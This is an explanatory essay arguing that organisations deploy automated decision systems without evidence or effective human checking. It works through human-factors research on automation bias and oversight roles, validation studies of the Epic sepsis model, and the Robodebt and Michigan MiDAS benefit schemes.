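# Deploying AI without scientific grounding or human oversight: the harms, why human checking fails, and what is proposed

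## The argument and the terms it uses

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, read medical scans, decide benefit claims and write software. Some critics argue that many organisations deploy these systems without evidence that the systems do what their makers claim, then let them run without anyone really checking the results. On this view, people come to harm that ordinary testing or checking would have prevented, and the people responsible for checking get worse at it the longer the system runs without them. Engineers and psychologists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, raised the same worry about aircraft, trains and chemical plants in the 1980s and 1990s, and much of the vocabulary comes from their work.

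For example, a clerk in a housing benefit office might use software that reads each application and its payslips and recommends a decision. No decision goes out until the clerk clicks "approve". The recommendations are nearly always right, and the clerk has sixty files to clear before lunch, so after some weeks the clerk stops opening the payslips. One morning the software mistakes a yearly bonus for a monthly wage and recommends stopping a tenant's payments. The clerk approves, and the tenant falls behind with the rent.

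The clerk has made an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice from a system. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose another tenant has enclosed a letter about a new baby, and the baby would raise the payment. The software does not read letters, so it marks the file as complete. The clerk would have to look for the problem unprompted, because the screen shows no doubtful recommendation to disagree with.

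### In, on and out of the loop

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes three positions a person can have towards an automated decision. A person in the loop approves every action before the system takes it, which suits decisions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory. A person on the loop follows the system's reports and gives it guidance while it acts by itself, which suits work that moves too fast for someone to approve each action. When the person is out of the loop, the system acts alone, perhaps after some initial instructions, for instance when people can't stay in regular contact with it.

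Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that having a person in the loop differs in kind from having one on the loop, though the prepositions suggest only a difference in distance. No output takes effect without the person in the loop, whereas outputs take effect unless the person on the loop intervenes. The clerk is in the loop if no letters go out when the clerk is off sick, and on the loop if they all go out, including the wrong ones. A small change of settings can move the clerk from the first role to the second. On a scale of automation levels published in 2000, the computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The scale treats this as one more step up, but it means that the clerk's silence now lets a letter go out instead of stopping it.

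The person's position also depends on the decision. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The driver is in the loop for the lane change, on the loop for the route, and absent from the braking when it happens, though the driver may have set its sensitivity beforehand. Baum and Laux count both setting such limits in advance and reviewing logs afterwards as on-the-loop roles. A weekly review of the benefit office's letters would come too late for this tenant, though it would help the next one.

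Nearly all the practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) said that approval in the loop is the usual arrangement today. Many expected to move to supervision on the loop as their confidence in the systems grew. One, speaking of the energy industry, hoped to see "how we can incrementally release the human". These are expectations, not records of what firms have done, but the growing confidence behind them may also make people check less.

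### Nominal and effective oversight

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people monitor, question, stop or reverse what an automated system does. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that an overseer typically has the authority to influence the system. The clerk has that authority but does not use it. This is nominal oversight, in which a person is present and may refuse, but the errors go through. Oversight is effective when the overseer finds and corrects them.

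Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge human oversight by whether it makes harms less likely and less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, from easiest to hardest. In a handover, the person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person picks out bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In what they call synergy, the person overrides the system when it is wrong and leaves it alone when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either would alone. A clerk who rejected every tenth recommendation at random would look diligent but achieve none of these. Gaube and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight gives an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so.

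European law contains both ideas. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", so a clerk's click may be enough to exempt a decision. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective oversight of high-risk systems. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory one in it. They reserve the term "human oversight" for the on-the-loop role, because someone whose click the process needs is part of what they should be watching. Most writers use the term more widely and would call the clerk a poor overseer. The argument does not depend on the narrower sense.

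The argument depends on a broad sense of unattended operation. A system runs unattended when nobody checks it or when a nominal checker does not examine its work, so the benefit software runs unattended even with the clerk sitting in front of it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe the same problem with AI agents, which are systems that carry out many steps towards a goal using tools, such as editing files or running code. Agents repeatedly ask their users for permission to continue, and users develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread after many harmless ones. Mitchell and colleagues summarise their position as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their position paper argues from other people's studies, so its weight depends on those studies.

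### Four premises and a conclusion

The argument has four premises. All of them are claims about fact, and evidence could show any of them to be false.

1. Systems that organisations deploy without evidence fail in ways that a test would have shown. This would be false if most of the harmful systems had passed a fair test on cases like the ones they later met, or if their failures came from conditions that no tester could have foreseen. Mitchell and colleagues give a reason to take the possibility of unforeseeable failure seriously with AI agents: nobody can list in advance all the sequences of actions an agent might take.

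2. Without an effective check, those failures reach people. Evidence against this would be that someone else usually catches the errors in time, such as tenants who appeal before they lose any money. It would also count against the premise if human checkers added as many errors as they removed, so that people fared no better with them than without.

3. Checking weakens as a system runs reliably and unattended. To refute this, researchers could follow people who supervise a reliable system for months and plant errors in its output. The premise fails if the supervisors find as many at the end as at the beginning and can still do the job by hand.

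4. Known practices in development and use would prevent much of the harm. Fair comparisons would tell against this if organisations adopted the practices and harm did not fall, or fell only at a cost out of proportion to the benefit.

The conclusion is that much of the harm is avoidable, but not by merely adding a person.

The words "not by merely adding a person" depend on premise 3, the claim that checking weakens. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms for this, including automation complacency, which means monitoring a system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and automation bias, which means giving the system's advice more weight than it deserves. Skills may also fade when people no longer use them. This is a problem because, as Bainbridge (1983) observed, the human operator may matter more as the control system becomes more advanced. Trials could still overturn this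 part of the conclusion if they showed that adding a reviewer, with no change to workload, training or screen design, reliably reduced the harm.

Premise 1, about systems that fail, is compatible with premise 3, about systems that run reliably, if the system is nearly always right and is wrong in a minority of cases that nobody tested. A clerk whose software got every third file wrong would keep reading the payslips. Premise 4 also limits premise 3. If checking weakened whatever anyone did, no way of arranging the work could help, and organisations could only test better beforehand or decline to deploy. So premise 3 has to mean that checking tends to weaken, but that people can slow this.

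A harm is "avoidable" when a test or check that people knew of at the time, and could afford, would probably have prevented it. The definition is limited to such checks because somebody can think of a precaution after any accident. The tenant's lost payments seem to have been avoidable. If one application in a hundred contains a yearly bonus, a trial of the software on 300 randomly chosen old files would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such application. Someone comparing the software's decisions with the correct ones could then have spotted the mistake.

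### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Most of this argument was in print by 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley published *Humans and Automation*. They divided the ways people deal with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off, as a driver does when engaging cruise control on a clear motorway and disengaging it on ice. Trust, workload and risk all influence this choice, and individuals differ so much that Parasuraman and Riley thought it hard to predict.

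Misuse means relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make wrong decisions. In 1995 the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, but the crew trusted it and let the ship drift off course for at least a day until it ran aground.

In disuse, people instead neglect automation that could help them. Parasuraman and Riley traced it mostly to false alarms, and to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a hazard is present in one moment out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99 per cent of hazards but also sounds in 5 per cent of safe moments. Over 100,000 moments it sounds 99 times for a real hazard and 4,995 times for nothing. Only about one alarm in fifty is real, and people soon learn to ignore it or turn it off. In 1987 a Conrail train failed to stop at a signal and collided with an Amtrak train. The US National Transportation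 Safety Board (NTSB) listed a muted warning whistle in the lead locomotive among the contributing factors. Disuse was only part of the explanation, since the probable cause included the engineer's impairment from marijuana and the lack of automatic backup devices.

Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate functions without due regard for the consequences for human performance, leaving the operator to do whatever the machine does not. Parasuraman and Riley added that abuse can promote misuse and disuse. Their account is an early form of the argument because it traces the clerk's inattention to the people who arranged the clerk's work. The definition is less relevant to premise 1, since it concerns how automation affects people rather than whether anyone has shown that the machine works.

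A collision on Washington's Metrorail the year before has both elements. In November 1995, after more wheels developed flat spots, the control centre's superintendent forbade controllers to let operators drive trains manually except in emergencies, whatever the weather. On the evening of 6 January 1996 it snowed, and trains began to slide past their platforms. One controller told investigators that he asked several times within half an hour for permission to allow manual driving and was refused each time, according to the NTSB's *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996). At about 10:40 p.m. a train overran the last station on the line, near Gaithersburg, Maryland, and struck an empty standby train about 470 feet further on, killing the operator.

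The brakes worked as specified, but their specification did not match the signalling design. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the transit authority, explains that the signalling design was safe only if trains could slow by at least 1.65 miles per hour every second, while the specification for the cars' anti-skid control required just 0.88 on very slippery rails. The cars had passed their acceptance test at 0.88. Nobody had dealt with the mismatch before automatic driving became the rule in all weathers, so meeting the specification did not show that the whole system could stop a train in snow.

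Human oversight was nominal that night, apparently not only because of inattention. The NTSB found that the controllers were responsible for day-to-day train operations but lacked the authority to carry out that responsibility, and that they did not see the accident developing. It worried that train operators would lose proficiency without regular manual practice, but did not name lost skill as a cause. The collision therefore supports the premise about missing checks better than the premise about checks that weaken over time.

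The NTSB's letter also illustrates the test of avoidability, because the NTSB indicates how likely each precaution was to have prevented the crash. Managers already knew that a standby train on the incoming track was an unnecessary risk, but had given only spoken instructions against it. The NTSB concludes that if they had put the instruction in writing and enforced it, the standby train would probably have been elsewhere and the collision would not have happened. That precaution was known, cheap and probably sufficient. The moving train had also lost its speed instruction at an earlier station and defaulted to a limit of 75 miles per hour instead of 59. A fail-safe design would probably have prevented the accident too, but it is debatable whether it was affordable, since a redesign costs far more than a memo. The case is weaker for data recorders on the trains, which the NTSB had recommended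 after a fatal accident in 1982. With them, managers might have found what was damaging the wheels, and then "perhaps" would not have banned manual driving, which is too uncertain a basis for calling a death avoidable.

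## What scientific grounding requires, and what happens without it

How far the first premise holds, that systems deployed without evidence fail in ways a test would have shown, depends on what counts as evidence. Scientific grounding means evidence, from a sound measure and a fair test, that a system does what its makers claim for the people and conditions it will meet. It comes down to four questions:

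- Does the thing the system predicts exist, and can anyone measure it?
- Was the test free of leaked answers?
- Does the result hold where the organisation will use the system?
- Does using the system improve outcomes?

The benefit office's software meets the measurement requirement, because a monthly wage is a real quantity that payslips record, but it could still fail every other requirement. If its makers tested it on old files that still contained the decision letters, it could have scored well by copying the letters, which new files do not have. If they used clean files from a city where few employers pay bonuses, the score would be weak evidence of how well the software works in this office. Even if it read every payslip correctly, it would not help tenants if payments still went out just as late.

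### A failure on each question

Software that infers emotion from faces fails as a measure of emotion. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) class this as a conceptually impossible task, meaning that nothing plausible connects the data with what is predicted. They quote Veale and Borgesius, who object that such products use oversimplified categories of emotion and wrongly assume that these hold in every culture. A high test score does not answer this objection. If the people who label the test photographs write "angry" under every scowl, software that matches their labels has learned to recognise scowls, which people also make in bright sunlight. The objection does not apply to software that only detects smiles, since anyone can check whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Raji and colleagues admit that arguments of this kind sometimes rest on contested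 philosophical grounds, and that critics may also need evidence of actual failures.

A test leaks answers when the system receives information that exists only because somebody already knows or suspects the answer. The Epic Sepsis Model seems to have had this problem. Epic Systems, which sells software to more than half of US hospitals, developed the model to score patients' risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. When building the model, Epic dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the model also took antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already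 suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order adds little to what the doctor knows.

A risk tool based on a large dataset can still be inaccurate in a particular place. US courts use the Public Safety Assessment, whose data cover 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions, to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant before trial. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) reports that in some places that use the tool, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those data, and that the tool led to too many detentions there. Suppose that 10 per cent of defendants with a certain score committed violence in the original data. Where the true rate is a tenth of that, a court that detains 100 people with that score prevents one of them from committing violence instead of ten, and the other 99 would not have committed any.

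Even an accurate prediction can lead to a harmful decision. Wang and colleagues cite evidence that higher bail can make a defendant more likely to reoffend. A court that sets high bail because of a high risk score may therefore help cause the offence, and the prediction is then counted as correct. Past records alone cannot show whether the score did any good, because that requires comparing outcomes with and without the system. *Bridging prediction and intervention in social systems* (2025) argues more generally that an isolated prediction task is too narrow a basis for designing or judging systems that inform decisions about people.

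### The Epic Sepsis Model per 1,000 hospital stays

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the model against the records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019. They used a clinical definition of sepsis, left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened, and found an area under the curve of 0.63.

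Nurses and doctors would probably learn more from the number of alerts to expect, which follows from the study's other figures.

- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 66 in every 1,000.
- The model flagged 33 per cent of these, so it caught about 22 cases per 1,000 stays and missed the other 44.
- It raised an alert in 18.1 per cent of all stays, or 181 per 1,000. Of these, 22 were right, which leaves 159 false alarms.

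About one alert in eight was correct. Picking 181 of the 1,000 patients at random would have found about 12 of the 66 cases. The model found 22, so it did better than chance, but not by much. Only about 5 of those 22 patients had not received antibiotics in time, and they are the ones an alert could have helped most.

The study is good evidence that a test would have shown the problem. It needed only stored records and standard statistics, and hundreds of hospitals were already using the model without an adequate independent evaluation. The study is weaker evidence of harm, because it measured the alerts and not what happened to patients as a result. Doctors may have spotted many of the 44 missed cases themselves.

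Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently. He considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients. A hospital that read only the headline number could not have noticed this difference. It also could not assume that another hospital's results would apply to it, because the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

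### What changed after 2021

In 2022, Epic released a second version, a different kind of model trained on a clinical definition of sepsis. Hospitals can adjust it to their own records. A 2026 study by Wong and colleagues covered 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, where version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently. Version 2 performed better at all four, with an area under the curve between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1. This time, the results supported Epic's own figures for the new version, 0.83 to 0.86.

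The table repeats the calculation for two of the four health systems, with the alert threshold set to catch 60 per cent of cases.

| Per 1,000 stays or visits | With sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2018–19 | 66 | 22 | 44 | 159 |
| Version 2, Michigan, 2024–25 | 41 | 25 | 16 | about 160 |
| Version 2, MetroHealth (Cleveland), 2023–24 | 18 | 11 | 7 | about 40 |

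The two Michigan rows are not directly comparable, because the later study defined sepsis differently and included everyone seen in the emergency department. A fairer comparison uses the patients whom both versions scored. Among them, 13 to 26 per cent of version 2's alerts were right, against 7 to 14 per cent of version 1's. The later row also leaves out 30 per cent of the hospital's sepsis patients. They met the criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, when Epic advises against relying on the scores.

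To catch 60 per cent of cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and MetroHealth at 35. With MetroHealth's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer cases. The difference between the two settings is a reason for local validation, which means testing a system on cases from the place where it will be used before its output affects anyone.

Results also depend on how researchers measure performance. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals where version 2 ran without showing its output to staff. When they counted each patient once, by the highest score, the area under the curve was 0.86, with 6 false alerts for every true one. It fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they checked hour by hour whether sepsis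 followed within eight hours of a score.

Counting each patient once makes the model look better than it is. It ignores false alarms that septic patients set off long before they fall ill, and most patients without sepsis go home within hours, which leaves little time for a false alarm. Hospitals often mute repeat alerts to spare their staff, and when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this muting, the figure fell to 0.53, barely better than chance. However, the hospitals in their study had not adjusted the model to local records, and the results of hourly scoring depend on the time windows that researchers choose. Wong and colleagues used different windows and got 0.75 to 0.86 over four hours.

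Some evidence also suggests that the model still depends on doctors' suspicions. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran a locally trained version 2 silently on 198,494 visits at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Across three established definitions of sepsis, the number of cases in these visits ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the area under the curve ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under the definition that Epic had used for training, the area was 0.89, but it fell to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before a doctor ordered a lactate test, as doctors commonly do when they suspect sepsis. Counting only scores from before the order for antibiotics made no difference, and Wong and colleagues found much smaller drops at their four sites.

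None of these studies tested whether version 2 saves lives. The best evidence of benefit from a sepsis alert is for another system, TREWS. In a study of 6,877 patients at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, according to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. The review adds that clinicians were not randomly assigned to respond quickly. Wards that answered alerts quickly may also have had more time to treat patients well, which could explain some of the difference.

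Hospitals have been slow to act on the evidence about version 1. By August 2025, according to Epic, 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

### How far the problem extends

One vendor's model cannot establish a general premise, and Raji and colleagues tried to look more widely. They started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies that journalists had helped to compile, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which a system described as AI or data-driven had failed and so caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into four classes:

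- Impossible tasks. Besides emotion inference, Raji and colleagues include most predictive policing, because accurate data on when and where crimes occur do not exist.
- Engineering failures, in design, implementation or safety features. Idaho officials built a formula for disabled people's Medicaid allowances after throwing out two-thirds of their records because of errors.
- Failures after deployment, when a system meets conditions, attackers or uses its makers did not plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
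- Communication failures, in which sellers misstate what a product can do. After a civil liberties group found that Amazon's face recognition falsely matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots, Amazon replied that police should demand at least 95 per cent confidence. Its own marketing had used 80 or 85 per cent.

Another case shows how a little testing might have helped. In 2015 Educational Testing Service used voice recognition to find people who had sat English exams in place of visa applicants in the United Kingdom. It marked 58 per cent of 58,459 tests as invalid and another 39 per cent as questionable. The Home Office, the interior ministry, began cancelling visas without first getting an expert opinion on the method. Experts later disagreed about the error rate, estimating it at between 1 and 30 per cent. If these rates apply to the roughly 34,000 "invalid" results, between about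 340 and 10,000 of them were wrong. A trial on recordings of candidates whose identity was certain could have narrowed that range before anyone lost a visa.

More broadly, Raji and colleagues argue that debates about AI ethics tend to assume the systems work. People debate whether a hiring tool is fair or explainable when it may not pick good employees at all. In their view, a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its harms.

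Their collection cannot show how often AI systems fail, because they chose only cases of failure. Some examples are also dated, such as a search engine's language model that answered a question about seizures with a list of things not to do. The failures after deployment fit the premise least well, since some of them might have escaped any reasonable test. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which reprints the classification, warns that some failures of general-purpose AI may appear only in real use, so even an informative evaluation can miss them. Hospitals can reduce this risk with a silent trial, in which a system runs on live cases but staff do not see its output. However, such a trial cannot show how staff will respond to the alerts.

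Wang and colleagues make a stronger claim about a narrower group of systems. They use "predictive optimization" to mean using machine learning to predict someone's future and then making a decision about that person on the strength of the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 candidates, and examined eight in detail, including tools for bail, hiring, lending and child protection. They looked for seven flaws in each:

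- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.
- Developers measure a stand-in for what they care about.
- The training data differ from the place of use.
- Social outcomes are hard to predict at all.
- Errors fall unequally on different groups.
- People cannot effectively contest the result.
- People learn to game the system.

The health company Optum, for example, wanted to find patients with the greatest medical needs but predicted their health care costs instead. A sick person who cannot get to a doctor has low costs and so looks healthy. On the difficulty of prediction, Wang and colleagues cite a finding that COMPAS, a tool US courts use to predict reoffending, had access to 137 inputs but was only about as accurate as a simple model with two.

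They report evidence for all seven flaws in all eight systems, and conclude that developers should have to justify such a system before anyone uses it. But they rate the evidence as only partial or circumstantial in 34 of the 56 combinations of flaw and system. They attribute this largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of research, which is plausible. Missing information cannot confirm a flaw, but it does support their view that developers should bear the burden of proof, because outsiders can hardly test a product whose details they cannot see.

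Defenders of these systems reply that the alternatives are also bad, because judges are inconsistent and biased, and officials often write eligibility rules whose effects nobody tests. Wang and colleagues accept much of this, but answer that officials could test their rules, and that simple formulas often predict about as well as machine learning. Other defenders point to decisions that need only a prediction. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, a person only needs to know whether it will rain, because carrying it does not affect the weather. Wang and colleagues say they found no real policy problem like this.

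Wang and colleagues' claim that redesign cannot easily remove the flaws is more doubtful as a general rule, since Epic's redesign clearly improved its sepsis model. But sepsis is a process in the body, and they expect social outcomes such as crime to be harder to predict. The first premise does not depend on their claim about redesign, because it requires only that a fair test would have exposed the failure.

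### Knowing that a system works and knowing why

Useful technologies have often arrived before anyone could explain them, so requiring scientific grounding may seem too strict. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) gives the example of aspirin, which dates from 1897 but had no explanation until 1995. The mechanism of the wakefulness drug modafinil is still unknown, according to its leaflet. Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for the practice of using an answer now and explaining it later, if ever. Machine learning adds to this debt quickly because it finds patterns that predict well without supplying a theory of why.

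Answering the four questions does not require knowing a mechanism, so the history, though accurate, is not an objection to grounding. A trial can show that a drug keeps people awake without showing how. Epic's two models illustrate the difference between being able to explain a model and having evidence that it works. Version 1 was a regression with fixed weights, one of the easier kinds of model to inspect, and it performed poorly. Version 2 combines many decision trees and is harder to explain, yet the evidence for it is better.

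Explanations matter most when conditions change, because someone who understands why a system works has some idea of where it will stop working. Zittrain describes how students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that people saw no difference, but Google's image recognition software classified it as guacamole. Without an explanation, the only safe course is to test the system again in each new setting, so intellectual debt makes local validation more important.

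Zittrain's example of two booksellers is harder to reconcile with the first premise. One Amazon seller automatically priced a book about flies at 99.83 per cent of a rival's price, while the rival set its price at 127.059 per cent of the first seller's. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the cheaper copy reached $1.7 million. Both rules made commercial sense, and testing either one alone would probably have revealed no problem.

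Zittrain would accept some such debt. He would worry about a machine's health predictions but not its pizza recipes. He proposes a public "balance sheet" of the places where society relies on answers it cannot explain, and suggests that companies deposit copies of widely used data sets and algorithms for academics to study. Dutta and colleagues note that Epic already makes full details of how it developed version 2 available to its customers. Under Zittrain's proposal, researchers elsewhere could examine them too.

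## Harms when nobody checks what a system does

The second premise is that without an effective check, a system's mistakes reach people. Two government schemes, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in the US state of Michigan, are good tests of this because officials later reviewed their decisions in bulk. Neither scheme used machine learning. In IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the lawyer Raymond Sun says Robodebt was "not technically an AI system", and the judge in a lawsuit over MiDAS called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Both applied fixed rules simple enough to work through with a calculator, which makes it easier to separate the harm done by a bad rule from the harm done because nobody examined its results.

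### Robodebt

Australian law bases each fortnight's benefit on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. For years, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings that recipients declared with the yearly figures that employers gave the tax office. It treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files each year and contacted the recipients. If that did not settle the matter, they required employers to give more exact details of what they had paid.

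Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, dropped most of this work. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), described the process in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department sent people letters telling them to explain the discrepancy online. If someone did not reply, gave no adequate explanation or simply confirmed the employer's total, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer had stated. Where the fortnightly amount was too high for the benefit paid, the software recorded a debt, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

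Mia is an invented student under simplified benefit rules. The full benefit is $500 a fortnight, and recipients may earn $150 a fortnight before they lose 50 cents of it for every further dollar. From July to December, Mia works full-time, earns $1,600 a fortnight and claims nothing. In January she leaves the job to start a course, and for the next 13 fortnights she earns nothing and receives the full benefit, exactly as the law allows.

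Her employer has reported $20,800 for the tax year, which runs from July to June, without giving the dates she worked. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to $800 each, which is $650 over the limit and would cut the benefit by $325. The software therefore records an overpayment of $325 for each of her 13 fortnights on benefit, or $4,225 in all, and the penalty brings the bill to $4,647.50. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that she earned as much in June as in July. If the employer had given her leaving date, or someone had phoned to ask for it, the money could have been spread over the right 13 fortnights and no debt would have been found. Averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as an expert who reported to the commission explains in Austaxpolicy.

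Before Robodebt, officers used averaging in limited circumstances, often when the recipient agreed that it matched what they had earned. It was never good proof of a debt, but the officers' discretion probably kept it from doing much damage. Robodebt made it the default. By 27 January 2017, 76 per cent of the people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, 99,404 people in all.

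The commission's own account suggests that the scheme needed more than "a human in the loop", which IDM's article gives as the commission's key message. In 2015 the department also ran a manual version, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the employers' figures when recipients did not respond. Staff who averaged Mia's income would have billed her the same $4,225. The older reviews protected people because officers had to look for evidence before they raised a debt, and had the power to demand it from employers.

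Officials knew of the fault before the scheme began, and received further warnings while it ran:

- In late 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A policy adviser warned that the resulting debts might be wrong.
- In February 2015 a minute to ministers passed on the department's advice that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, officials had drafted a proposal for Cabinet that said no new law was necessary and did not mention averaging.
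- The 2015 pilots showed that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so averaging was likely to decide most cases. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots.
- In December 2016 and January 2017 newspapers and social media carried many accounts of plainly wrong debts. Ministers insisted that the system had not changed.
- In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised, in a draft, that the government could not use averaging in this way. The Department of Social Services never had the draft completed and did not act on it.
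- In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that averaging alone could not prove a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop.

The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at the beginning of 2017. The government eventually refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. Fewer than 100,000 people in the online system had averaged debts by late January 2017, so most of the 381,000 probably got their debts after that, although the two counts may not cover quite the same groups. The refunds went to people who had repaid debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the department may really have overpaid some of them. *Accountability and justice*, the report of an earlier inquiry, puts the number of people with illegitimate debts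 at about 433,000, including people who had repaid nothing.

Several bodies could have caught the errors. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside some debts because averaging incomes could not prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's incomes, and it could do so more easily because the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme's legality in 2017. He left his doubts out of his report after the Department of Social Services gave him a false explanation, and ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

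Recipients could not easily catch the errors themselves because the debt notices did not explain the calculation. The department also asked about earnings up to five years old, although its website had told people to keep payslips for only six months.

The department's own earlier checks would have caught the error. It is less clear whether the department could have afforded to keep them, because it was now sending 20,000 notices a week and the promised savings depended on keeping staff out of the process. But comparing a few hundred pilot cases with payslips would probably have been enough to show that the rule was wrong, and would have cost little. The commission also recommended that agencies make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An expert who saw this rule would have needed only one case like Mia's to find the fault.

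### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in about 2013. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC*, it handled fraud in five steps:

1. The software looked for discrepancies between claimants' records and the wages that employers reported.
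2. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days on paper.
3. It recorded fraud if the claimant did not answer in time or chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant also denied giving false information on purpose.
4. It issued notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the amount.
5. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, it had tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take money from wages.

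Fraud requires intent, which the software could not judge. It also applied a form of averaging to wages. One claimant's notice listed her wages as $733.45 for every week from 5 April to 28 June 2014, and the agency demanded $362 for each week plus a penalty of four times the total. She later admitted fraud in a settlement, so her notice shows how the method worked but not that she was wrongly accused.

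Michigan's unemployment agency let software decide fraud cases by itself until August 2015. It later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 onwards that nobody had appealed. Its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, reported the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), separating cases the software decided alone from cases it passed to an investigator.

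| Who handled the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed | Number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

If investigators had also handled the first group, and the agency had later reversed only 44 per cent of those findings, there would have been about 16,500 fewer wrongful findings. This is only a rough estimate of the effect of human review, because the cases were not assigned at random. Investigators may have received the cases with the strongest evidence, in which case some of the gap would have appeared even without their review.

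A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. According to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They may have had to repay the benefits but not owed the penalty. Other sources report higher error rates. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early review of some of the cases found the system wrong 93 per cent of the time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives 92 per cent, because only 8 per cent of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. The 92 per cent figure is a poor estimate for claimants in general, since people with a good case are more likely to appeal.

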